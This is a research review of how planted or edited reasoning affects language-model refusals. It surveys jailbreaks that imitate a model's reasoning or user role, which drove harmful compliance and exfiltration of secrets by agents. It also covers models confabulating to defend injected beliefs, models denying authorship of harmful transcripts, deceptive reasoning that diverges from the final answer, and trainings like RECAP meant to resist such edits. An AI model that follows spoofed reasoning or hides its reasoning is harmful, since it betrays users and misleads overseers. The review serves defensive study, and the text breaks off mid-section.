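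The researchers edited half of the traces and left the other half alone, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In most of the tests, they warned the model that someone might have changed its trace. In early trials without the warning, the model never commented on the edits. With the warning, its accuracy at detecting edits was usually only slightly above 50%, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the last half of the trace. When the model had to spot the edit while continuing a partial trace, its accuracy was similar or lower.

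These results rule out reliable detection, but the samples are too small for "not significantly above chance" to rule out a weak ability to detect edits. Accuracy has to differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points to be significant on 200 questions, and by about 18 on the 30 competition problems. A model with a true accuracy of 55% would usually fall short of both thresholds.

Models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. This suggests that any ability they have comes from spotting odd reasoning in general rather than from recognizing their own style.

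The one clear success came when Napa and colleagues told the models that their traces contained an edit and asked where it was. The models located an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest, unrelated to any of the questions, between 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 89.5% (Qwen3) of the time, but located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. In the test of whether an edit had occurred, accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was relevant but didn't follow from the reasoning. Sentences planted in refusal experiments are nearly always relevant to the request, so they resemble these relevant insertions.

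An earlier informal study, which Napa and colleagues cite, found that an edit's meaning affects whether models notice it. It tested DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, again with a warning. Both models rarely noticed missing words or sentences, and they were no better than chance at picking out a paraphrased sentence. R1 more often flagged edits that contradicted its instructions or affected a decision.

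In the clearest case, a system prompt told R1 to give harmful medical advice and to call out any foreign thoughts. The researchers cut the trace about halfway and inserted a reminder to give accurate and ethical advice. R1 called the reminder tampering in 38% of runs, compared with 2% without an edit, and its harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%. The prompt had asked for this reaction, so the 38% rate is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. The result does show that an edit that reverses a decision is easier to notice than one that changes a step in a calculation, and most edits in refusal experiments are meant to reverse a decision.

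### What silence about an edit implies

If a model that usually refuses complies after an experimenter inserts a sentence into its reasoning trace, the sentence's meaning may have changed the answer, or the model may have suspected interference and behaved differently. The second explanation is unlikely for the open models in these studies because they rarely detected edits. This inference is strongest when the edits are fluent and relevant and the experiment doesn't mention tampering, and weaker when an edit flatly contradicts what the model was about to do.

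A model's failure to mention an inserted sentence tells us much less when the refusal rate stays the same. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have considered and rejected it without saying that it was foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models rejected inserted reasoning and whether they said it was foreign. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent games or blockbusters, and for each model kept those on which its choice stayed the same across seven rewordings. They then inserted reasoning that favored the other option, cut it off mid-sentence, and let the model continue.

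They recorded resistance when the final choice moved away from the planted one. For detection, they asked the model afterward whether someone else had written any part of its earlier output. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the planted reasoning in about 35% of cases and never made the claim about untouched text. It resisted in 48.6%. Combining these figures with the rates that Wang and colleagues give for the mixed cases yields an approximate breakdown:

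| | Moved away from the planted choice | Followed the planted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 24% | 11% |
| Said the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

In 65% of runs the model did not identify the planted text as foreign, but in more than a third of those it still went back toward its own preference. An experimenter who assumed that the model accepted any text it didn't identify would have misread a quarter of all runs. Assuming that the model rejected any text it did identify would also have led to errors, because in 11% of runs it identified the text and followed it.

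Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model flags an inserted passage, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affects whether it resists. On-policy edits, which match the model's style, should therefore lower detection without removing the resistance that comes from a trained preference. Refusal is a much stronger trained tendency than a taste in games, so models may well resist more when an edit conflicts with it.

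These results are limited because the researchers planted the text in a reasoning block within the visible reply, since outsiders can't edit Claude's hidden reasoning. The detection rate also depends on how they asked, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning under their most effective questioning. A model can also deny authorship for the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful coding transcripts along with other models', and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident.

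Detection is also more common in settings closer to safety. When Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts in which it appeared to have taken harmful actions, it denied having written them 88% of the time. They couldn't measure a false-positive rate because the model seldom produces such transcripts itself, so some of these denials may only mean that the model thinks it wouldn't behave that way. Either way, a developer who uses such transcripts to test whether a model continues bad behavior may overestimate how safe it is.

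When inserted text has little effect on a model's final answer, it may still have influenced the model strongly, with the model's later reasoning correcting for it just as strongly. Comparing answers forced immediately after the insertion with answers given after the model continues reasoning would separate the two effects.

### Beliefs that a warning does not dislodge

If the main problem is that models fail to notice an error, pointing it out should help. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) tested this on a false belief about what the user had asked for. Ou planted the belief by changing the model's activations, not by editing the trace. While the model read a request for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, Ou added a pattern recorded when the same model was about to write about another, such as a quark. The prompt stayed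 the same, and Ou made no further changes once the model began to write.

Six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters took the planted topic as their task. Asked to repeat the request word for word, they named the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou then added warnings to the prompt and scored the haikus of the four models that reliably finished one:

| Warning | Planted topic only | Both topics | Requested topic only | Neither |
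|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Names the requested topic | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| Asks the model to reread the request | 77% | 13% | 4% | 6% |
| Vague remark that something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% | 5% |

The warnings produced more haikus that mentioned both topics but almost no full recoveries. Each row covers 96 haikus, and repeated samples from the same combination were nearly identical, so the 3% and 4% may come from only one or two combinations.

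The warning changed the traces more than the answers. Without a warning, the models reasoned about the planted topic with no sign of conflict. With a warning, they often discussed the discrepancy and then returned to the planted topic. In 29% of the warned traces from the 7-billion-parameter model, the model invented a story in which the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. This was most common (46%) when the warning named the true topic. It is hard to judge whether a trace contains such a story, and a human coder working blind agreed with the language model's labels on 21 of 24 traces.

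A plain-text version of the experiment had the opposite result. Ou replaced the change in activations with a written request for the other topic and kept the warning that named the original one. The 7-billion-parameter model then followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases. Evidently, a warning can correct a false belief that comes from text even if it has almost no effect on the same belief when altered activations produce it. Edited traces also work through text, so they are probably closer to the plain-text case, although Ou put the text in the prompt, not in the trace.

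The difference may come from what the model can check. It draws on its stored representation of the prompt as it writes each word, and Ou had altered that representation. Editing a trace leaves the representation of the request intact, so a model that has drifted toward complying can still return to it. The models' stories about the user also show that a trace can respond to new information while the answer follows something else. Giving those traces as text to the same model, with its activations unaltered, would show how much of the planted belief the text alone conveys. The steering experiment included a similar test, in which an unsteered model was given complying traces.

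## Fake reasoning planted in the prompt

Some attackers try to get harmful answers by sending a model text that imitates its reasoning. These attacks are in effect unplanned experiments on how the content of reasoning affects the answer, since the model and the request stay the same while the reasoning in the prompt changes. However, attackers have little reason to find out which part of the text produced the answer, so most attacks lack the comparisons an experiment would include.

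*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the most useful exception. A prompt injection is text from a low-authority source, such as a webpage, that a model follows as if it came from a source with more authority. In the paper's main version of the attack, the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning.

### How far compliance rose

Ye and colleagues sent the StrongREJECT requests to six OpenAI models, both alone and with a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that it could help. With the request alone, the models complied 0% to 4% of the time. With the passage, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 complied 17% to 52% of the time. The average across the six was about 60%. Three models from other developers complied with 74% to 92% of the requests.

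These percentages aren't comparable with the StrongREJECT scores of Yamaguchi and colleagues, because Ye and colleagues used a different grader, a language model that counted an answer only if it supplied the harmful information. The same model had written the planted passages, which could have biased its grading, though other judges agreed with it on all 200 runs of a related experiment.

In that experiment, the models worked as agents with access to a file of secrets and had to summarize a webpage. Each of 100 pages contained a planted instruction to send the file to an outside server. With the instruction alone, the models tried to send the file in 0% to 2% of runs, except for GPT-OSS-20B, which tried in 26%. When a paragraph of imitated reasoning accompanied the instruction, the rates were 56% to 70%. The added paragraph must account for the increase, but its length could have contributed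 as well as the reasons it gave.

H-CoT, a 2025 attack, gives a model an altered version of its safety reasoning. It cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on several commercial models, according to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024). *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning can weaken a model's internal refusal signals.

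### Whether the justification has to make sense

If the planted reasoning worked by persuading the models, a bad argument should work less well than a good one. Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the plausible justifications for allowing the request with absurd ones, based on irrelevant circumstances such as the time of day. The two kinds succeeded about equally often, at 60% and 63%.

The researchers then had a language model reword each passage in ordinary prose, with instructions to preserve the content. Average compliance fell from 61% to 10%. The models complied with up to 4% of the bare requests, so the argument in ordinary prose added at most 10 percentage points, and the reasoning style added about 51 more.

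The form of the passage mattered far more than the quality of its argument. A content effect can therefore come from the style of the words as well as from what they assert. The absurd passages changed only the premises and still concluded that the model could help, so the results don't show that the conclusion is irrelevant. A passage in the same style that concluded against helping, or reached no conclusion, would test that.

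The importance of style in the prompt seems to conflict with results from inside the trace, where matching the model's style did little to make inserted sentences more effective. Perhaps style matters so much in a prompt because it affects whether the model treats the passage as its own reasoning. Inside the trace, the text's position may already be enough for the model to treat it that way.

### How a model tells whose words it is reading

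Software inserts markers into a conversation to label each part with a role, such as system (the developer's standing instructions), user, tool (outside data), reasoning or answer. Training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others. Users can't type the real markers, so a model could always identify the role of a piece of text from the most recent marker before it.

To measure what models do instead, Ye and colleagues trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one under all five role labels. For each token, the probe received the activation vector h and learned to estimate

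P(role | h) = softmax(W h + b),

where W and b are the fitted weights and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The words were identical under every label, so the probe could only learn how the label itself changed the activations. The researchers call the estimated probability of the reasoning role "CoTness".

They applied the probe to an ordinary conversation with GPT-OSS-20B about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, which fell to 83% when they removed all the markers. When they instead labeled the whole conversation as user text, CoTness was still 85%, and the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. In four open models, text written by users kept a 76% to 88% probability of being user text even when it was labeled as coming from a tool.

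Ye and colleagues conclude that models identify speakers by style and that the labels hardly matter when the two conflict. The probe shows only that reasoning-like style moves the activations in much the same direction as the reasoning label does. It doesn't show that the model tracks the speaker with a single internal variable, or that its answers depend on that direction.

The researchers also changed one feature of the planted passages at a time and reported the results for GPT-OSS-20B:

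| Change to the planted passage | CoTness | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| First-person pronouns replaced | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewording | 20% | 10% |

Compliance falls almost in step with CoTness. Syntax accounts for the largest drop, 35 points, while the 3-point drop for pronouns is small enough to be noise. The drops for pronouns, five phrases and syntax add up to 57 points, more than the 51 from complete rewording, so their effects overlap. The 61% in the top row equals the average over all six models and conflicts with the rate above 80% that the researchers report elsewhere for the same model. The order of the rows is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

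*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that style is only part of the explanation. The researchers gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked who had sent a particular message. Both misleading content and misleading structure, such as imitations of the role markers, often led every model to the wrong answer, but some models relied more on content and others on structure. The researchers argue that style, structure and true markers nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so a model can learn to use any of them and make few errors until they conflict.

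The source a statement is credited to can also change how much weight a model gives it. In the arithmetic tests of *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models adopted a wrong value more often when the text credited it to a tool than to the user. Users' claims carried more weight when they described carrying out a computation. In tests on moral questions, no model in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) was more likely to adopt a position credited to the user than one credited to the model itself. Neither study used harmful requests, but both varied the claimed source while keeping the statement fixed, which most attacks don't do.

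### Whether role confusion causes the compliance

Ye and colleagues argue that models comply because they mistake planted text for text with more authority. Their evidence for planted reasoning comes from 626 attempts on GPT-OSS-20B, with two attempts per request, one using the original passage and one using the reworded passage. When they grouped the attempts by CoTness score, the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest 90%.

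Much of that range may only reflect the difference between original and reworded passages. If the model complied with more than 80% of the originals and 10% of the reworded ones, a score that only separated the two kinds would produce nearly the same range. If it complied with only 61% of the originals, the score would also have to separate successful originals from failed ones. One of the paper's authors, commenting online as charlescye, accepted that CoTness predicts success poorly among passages of the same style. He also said that the rewording changes many things at once, which makes other explanations hard to rule out.

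An experiment with planted user commands gives better evidence. The researchers kept the command the same and varied the surrounding text in 212 ways, many of which made a false claim about who was speaking. Across 1,000 sampled attempts, the success rate rose with the probe's estimate of the probability that the command was user text, from 2% at the lowest estimates to 70% at the highest.

In a comment, charlescye compares this to an instrumental-variables design. Economists who can't control a cause directly look for something that changes it and can affect the outcome only through it. Here the surrounding text changes the perceived role while the command stays the same. But a false claim about the speaker might also affect compliance in other ways, such as by making the command more prominent or the page more confusing. He replies that any hidden factor would have to vary with the true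 labels, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence compliance, and that such a factor would be the perceived role or a part of it. This is persuasive for a factor that explains the probe's scores, but the surrounding text could also affect compliance in a way the probe doesn't measure.

Changing the activations directly would avoid this problem. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, tried it on GPT-OSS-20B with 16 harmful requests. He reproduced the main effects, then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction while keeping the text fixed. Compliance hardly changed, but a direction built to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle the question.

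Mogford then replaced the activations of the successful planted passage with those of its reworded version, and compliance fell from 75% to 25%. Random changes of the same size reduced compliance just as much, so the fall can't be attributed to the role signal. He also found that about 95% of the difference in activations between the two versions lay outside the directions the probe uses. This suggests that the probe tracks something that accompanies the real cause, although he considers the question open.

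Another group later steered the same model's activations for a command planted in a webpage from "tool" toward "user", which raised the command's success rate from almost 0% to almost 80%. The group did not steer toward the reasoning role, so the causal evidence is stronger for text that imitates a user than for text that imitates the model's reasoning.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey, who work for a security company, tested an adapted role probe on two other open models. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. On one model, a successful injection scored higher than a harmless text 82% of the time, and a failed injection did so 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the other model, the figures were 80% and 76%. The score is therefore related to whether an injection succeeds, but weakly on the second model. Gupta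 and Tembey note that differences in wording, length or source could explain such gaps.

### Warnings and newer models

If a model mistakes planted reasoning for its own, a general warning may not help. One of the paper's authors later reported a follow-up on another set of harmful requests, in which the system prompt told the models to watch for manipulative messages and imitated reasoning in particular:

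| Model | Compliance without the warning | Compliance with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models' traces often mentioned the warning but didn't connect it to the planted passage. The author thinks the models failed to recognize where the passage came from, since a model that recognized it and chose to follow it would probably have shown this in its trace. This fits the finding that open models rarely notice edits to their traces. The warning was also general, and one that pointed to the planted passage might have worked better, since a specific warning usually worked in the plain-text version of Ou's haiku experiment.

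In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues said that the newest closed models mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still don't identify its source correctly. In comments, charlescye called this a suspicion, based partly on an informal impression that models that notice tampering also resist injections better.

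If the suspicion is right, it affects how trace edits should be interpreted. A model that discounts its own trace would behave much the same after an experimenter edited it, whatever the model's attitude to the request. Its traces would also be weaker evidence about its behavior. Edelman and colleagues' results from October 2026 suggest that current models still confuse speakers, at least when injected text imitates a user. In their own test environment, injections that combined false style with false structure succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they succeeded 72.5% of the time.

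### Turning an attack into an experiment

Attackers keep the prompts that work and seldom publish the ones that fail. Ye and colleagues limited this selection by sending each passage once, without revising it after a failure, but they had first developed the method for a red-teaming contest, which they won. Their results show that imitated reasoning can override refusal, but not how often similar reasoning changes the outcome when a model produces it itself.

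Length is another problem. Adding a passage to a request changes the amount of text, its style and its argument together, so a comparison with the bare request can't separate their effects. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* suggests that harmless text alone can weaken refusal. Ye and colleagues' reworded passages partly control for this, since they kept the argument and stayed within a paragraph, but no condition in the chat experiment used neutral text in the reasoning style.

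Edelman and colleagues gave agents the same malicious tasks in two ways, directly from the user and through text planted in a tool's output. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the planted tasks and 28.6% of the user's, so the source of the request made almost no difference to how often it refused. Without that comparison, its refusals of planted tasks could be mistaken for resistance to planted text. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 43.2% of the planted tasks and 65.5% of the user's, so it resisted some tasks because of where they came from.

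For planted reasoning, a proper experiment would need several comparisons:

- a passage of the same length and style about an unrelated harmless subject
- a passage in the same style that argues against helping
- a reworded passage that independent readers have checked for equal meaning and length
- the same passage inside the model's true trace, to measure what its place in the prompt contributes
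- requests chosen in advance, including some that the model refuses only part of the time, with every attempt reported

These comparisons would still leave open how the passage acts, because the model writes its own trace after reading it. Let c be the planted passage. The probability of refusal is then

Σᵣ P_M(r | x, c) · p(M, xc, r),

where xc is the request with the passage added and r is a finished trace. The passage can change which traces the model writes, and it can change how the model answers after a given trace. To separate the two, an experimenter could collect the traces that the model wrote with the passage present, put them after the bare request, and have the model answer. This is the design that Yang and colleagues used with steering. If compliance stayed high, the passage would have worked mainly by changing the trace. If it fell back toward zero, the model would have needed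 the passage in view when it answered. Only two of the six models in the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, have open weights and would allow the test.

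## Training models to overrule edited reasoning

To measure a content effect, researchers compare one model's answers under two reasoning traces. Training studies add a second comparison by training the model further and repeating the same edit on the same requests. If the edit now changes the answers less, the strength of the content effect depends on training, as the refusal rate does, and isn't a fixed result of how language models process text.

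Peng and colleagues found that models tend to follow reasoning openings written by other models, then trained two models not to. Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Unlike in ordinary safety training, many of the reasoning traces start with text that leads toward the wrong answer.

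### How RECAP works

The training set has 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For about half of the requests, the reasoning trace starts with 500 inserted words. For the other requests and all the mathematics problems, the trace starts empty.

The openings for harmful requests come from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has little safety training. The model wrote five traces per request, and the researchers kept one that a safety classifier labeled unsafe or, if there were none, the one it rated least likely to be safe. For the harmless requests, the researchers first trained the same model on examples of careful refusal until it refused too much, then collected its over-cautious reasoning.

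During training, the model continues from each opening 16 times and writes 16 answers. The reward R depends only on the request and the final answer, so the reasoning itself earns nothing. The training algorithm, DAPO, converts each reward into an advantage relative to the other runs:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The update raises the probability of the words in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. It applies only to the words after the inserted part, so the model learns to continue from an unsafe opening without learning to write one. If 4 of 16 runs abandon the unsafe reasoning and refuse, those four get positive advantages, and the model becomes more likely to do the same in the future. If all 16 runs fail or all 16 succeed, DAPO drops the prompt.

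This last rule may explain part of RECAP's benefit. A model that already refuses every plainly harmful request learns little from more of them, but an unsafe opening to its reasoning makes those requests difficult again. That would fit the training curves for disguised harmful requests, where plain DAPO improved faster at first but then slowed, while RECAP kept improving and overtook it.

### Results with and without an unsafe opening

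Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They compared RECAP with supervised fine-tuning on two published sets of safe reasoning (STAR-1 and SafeChain), supervised fine-tuning on RECAP's own prompts, and DAPO on the same prompts without openings. The DAPO comparison is the most useful because only the openings differ.

The reported gains over DAPO are 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks (requests that disguise their purpose) and 7.8% in helpfulness on harmless requests that look harmful. These are relative gains, each averaged over two models and two tests. In percentage points, they are about 10, 15 and 6.

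The first figure can mislead because one of its two tests inserts an unsafe opening. On the other test, without an opening, RECAP gained 2.9 points in the 8B model and nothing in the 14B model, since DAPO had already brought both models to about 97% or higher. The helpfulness gain comes mainly from the 8B model. DAPO had lowered that model's XSTest score from 90.4 to 78.0, and with RECAP it scored 91.9, so RECAP mostly avoided a side effect of the safety training. The jailbreak gain is harder to explain as practice for the test, because the jailbreak tests contain no inserted reasoning.

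The effect of an opening appears most clearly when the same 313 StrongREJECT requests are run with and without one. The test openings came from the 1.5B model, a different model from the one that supplied the training openings. The scores are percentages of safe answers:

| Model | Further training | No opening | Unsafe opening | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 57.8 | 45.1 | −12.8 |
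| Llama-8B | Supervised, same prompts | 73.5 | 57.5 | −16.0 |
| Llama-8B | DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | −17.6 |
| Llama-8B | RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-14B | None | 68.7 | 49.2 | −19.5 |
| Qwen-14B | Supervised, same prompts | 85.4 | 59.1 | −26.3 |
| Qwen-14B | DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | −18.5 |
| Qwen-14B | RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | −1.0 |

Supervised training and DAPO made the models safer without making them less sensitive to the opening. The best evidence that training can change the content effect comes from the DAPO and RECAP versions of the 14B model. Without an opening, each gave about 3 unsafe answers out of 313, so an evaluation without edits would have rated them as equally safe. With an opening, the DAPO version gave 61 and the RECAP version gave 6.

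One stronger edit replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and closed it, so the model had to answer at once. The 8B and 14B models gave safe answers 70.3% and 73.5% of the time after DAPO, and 98.1% and 96.5% after RECAP. Since RECAP always let the model continue its trace during training, the models must also have learned to answer differently after a finished trace they could not correct.

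In the other, they let the model continue from the unsafe opening, told it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserted the opening again. Repeated edits had overcome DeepSeek R1's refusal in the insurance fraud example. Over three rounds, the DAPO model's score fell from 79.2 to 70.3 and then 69.7, while the RECAP model's fell from 98.7 to 98.1 and then 97.4. The RECAP model gave 4, 6 and 8 unsafe answers in those rounds, and three rounds are too few to show whether the rise levels off.

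### Which openings teach a model to recover

Peng and colleagues varied the openings in further runs on the 8B model, using only the 2,000 safety prompts and inserting openings only for harmful requests. Whether the opening was safe or unsafe mattered most. On StrongREJECT, the model trained with safe openings scored 71.9, the one trained without openings 97.4, and the one trained with unsafe openings 98.1. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the scores were 33.9, 63.4 and 89.5, in the same order. A model given a safe opening can earn its reward by continuing it, so it gets little practice at recognizing harm for itself.

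They also varied the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe opening. The WildJailbreak score rose from 67.2 at a quarter to 85.8 at three-quarters, then fell to 80.4 when every harmful request got one and the model never practiced starting a safe trace on its own. Helpfulness on XSTest fell steadily from 96.0 to 89.8 as the share grew. Lengthening the openings from 100 to 500 words raised the WildJailbreak score from 73.9 to 83.7, but at 700 words it was 80.6.

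Small differences between these runs may be noise. If each series kept the other setting at its default, the run with a half share and the run with 500 words used the same configuration but scored 79.3 and 83.7. The drop at 700 words is smaller than this 4.4-point difference, while the gap between safe and unsafe openings is more than ten times as large.

### The snowball effect and AdvChain

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, trained models for the same ability by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example traces. They wanted to counter what they call the snowball effect, where one small flaw in a trace leads to larger ones until the answer is harmful or needlessly cautious. They attribute this effect to safety training that usually shows models only flawless traces, so the models never see how to recover.

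To measure the effect, the researchers used WildJailbreak to test a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and a version of it fine-tuned on STAR-1. GPT-4o rated each reasoning step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In traces that began safely but led to a harmful answer, the average rating started below 1.5 and in many cases rose above 4 in the last steps. In a parallel analysis of needless refusals, helpfulness fell from above 4.5 to below 2.

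Selecting traces that start well and end badly guarantees such a curve, even if no step makes the next one worse. The ratings therefore show how these failures unfold, but not whether an early flaw causes them. Testing that would require inserting or removing the flaw and letting the model continue.

AdvChain's training examples contain inserted flaws. Zhu and colleagues started from safe traces in the STAR-1 data and had a stronger model insert two passages at a suitable point, one that begins to justify the harmful request and one that identifies the mistake and returns to refusing. The rest of the original trace follows. They made 800 such examples, plus 200 in which the reasoning wrongly treats a harmless request as suspicious and then corrects the mistake.

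Unlike RECAP, this method trains the model on every word of the trace, including the flawed passage. The model therefore learns to write flawed passages as well as recover from them, which could make such passages more common in its own reasoning.

The closest test to an editing experiment used 150 traces in which the DeepSeek model had refused. A stronger model rewrote each one to include a turn toward compliance, and the tested models continued from there. The first column gives the share of harmful answers, and the second the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused:

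| DeepSeek-R1-7B, further training | Harmful answers after the inserted turn | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 16.8% |
| STAR-1 (1,000 examples) | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 (15,000 examples) | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain (1,000 examples) | 9.3% | 18.0% |

STAR-1 is the fairest comparison because AdvChain's examples are edited versions of STAR-1's data. The large difference in harmful answers suggests that the added lapses and corrections made the model much less likely to follow an inserted turn. The gap between AdvChain and RealSafe-R1 is only 8 answers out of 150, so AdvChain's clearer advantage over RealSafe-R1 is that it refuses far fewer harmless requests. However, Zhu and colleagues counted refusals by matching keywords, and that method missed most refusals when Yang and colleagues checked it.

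In Qwen3-4B, the inserted turn produced harmful answers 30.0% of the time before training, 12.7% (19 answers) after STAR-1 and 8.7% (13 answers) after AdvChain. The difference between STAR-1 and AdvChain could easily be chance. The test also closely resembles the training data, since in both a stronger model rewrote a safe trace to add a turn toward compliance, so it can't show whether the model would recover from a different kind of lapse.

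### Recovery or distrust of a familiar opening

A similar concern applies to RECAP. Every opening it inserts during training steers toward the wrong response, so a model could earn high rewards by learning to recognize these openings and do the opposite, without reconsidering the request. In that case, training could still change the content effect, but only for text like the training examples.

Peng and colleagues have some evidence that the training also works against openings from a model other than the one used in training. They trained Qwen3-4B with openings from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from another family, and it scored 99.7 when tested with openings from the 1.5B DeepSeek model. It got the same score when trained with openings from a DeepSeek model, and 80.2 when trained with DAPO. The 8B RECAP model also did better than DAPO on five attacks that alter the prompt, scoring 79 to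 88 compared with 52 to 71.

The researchers also checked where the trained model first reconsidered. If it were only reacting to the join between the inserted text and its own, it should reconsider almost immediately, but only 31% of first reconsiderations came in the first quarter of its own text, and 12% came in the last quarter. On WildJailbreak requests with no inserted opening, the RECAP model reconsidered in 74.2% of traces, compared with 43.9% for the DAPO model. Distrust of inserted openings can't explain this difference, so the training changed how the model reasons on its own.

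An independent reproduction found smaller benefits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, rebuilt RECAP from its description because the code was not yet public. The table gives RECAP's gain over DAPO, in points, on the two jailbreak tests that both groups used:

| Model | Tested by | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | Peng and colleagues | +15.9 | +18.0 |
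| DeepSeek Llama-8B | Zhang and colleagues | +5.2 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | +14.1 | +12.3 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | Zhang and colleagues | +4.4 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Peng and colleagues | +9.9 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | −2.6 | −0.2 |

Several differences in setup could account for this. Zhang and colleagues' training set included WildJailbreak prompts, which made plain DAPO much stronger on that test and left RECAP less room to improve on it. They also scored answers as right or wrong, while Peng and colleagues' main runs used graded scores. When Peng and colleagues tried a right-or-wrong reward, RECAP's gain on WildJailbreak fell from 15.9 points to 9.3. Zhang and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, so they had little reason to get the best possible results from RECAP.

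The Self-ReSET method trains each model on its own mistakes instead of another model's. A monitoring program checks the traces that the model writes during training, cuts each one where it first becomes unsafe, and stores the opening. The model later restarts from these openings and gets a reward if its final answer is safe. The openings are on-policy, or close to it, because a recent version of the same model wrote them.

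To compare the methods, Zhang and colleagues gave each model unsafe traces on WildJailbreak requests, cut to various lengths. With 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning in place, the percentage of safe answers was:

| Model | No further training | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |

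The percentages fit sets of 131, 123 and 106 traces, so all versions of a model apparently received the same traces. RECAP clearly helped only the Llama model. That model's score of 45.5 is far below the 98.7 that Peng and colleagues report for the same base model, but WildJailbreak requests are harder to recognize as harmful than StrongREJECT's, and these were cases where a model had already failed.

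RECAP also did little against H-CoT, which disguises a harmful request within reasoning that seems harmless. The 7B and 8B DeepSeek models gave safe answers to 2.0% and 10.5% of H-CoT prompts after RECAP, compared with 3.0% and 1.0% after DAPO. Self-ReSET reached only 23.5% and 37.0%. RECAP's openings seem to teach models to recover from openly unsafe reasoning, whichever model wrote it, but do much less to help them recover from reasoning that hides the harm.

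Peng and colleagues do not report testing a trained model with a good opening to its reasoning, so it is unclear whether RECAP teaches a model to evaluate its trace or simply to give it less weight. A model that had learned to disregard inserted text might also ignore text added as a defense. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) describes such a defense for models that process both images and text, in which a monitor inserts a short reminder to think safely when the reasoning becomes unsafe. It cut the success rate of attacks by 30% to 60% without retraining, and a reminder in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Misleading reasoning can also come from outside the trace. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) puts it in earlier turns of the conversation.

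### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP rewards only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward by reasoning toward compliance and then refusing. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often five open models without RECAP training reason toward compliance and then refuse, or reason toward refusal and then comply.

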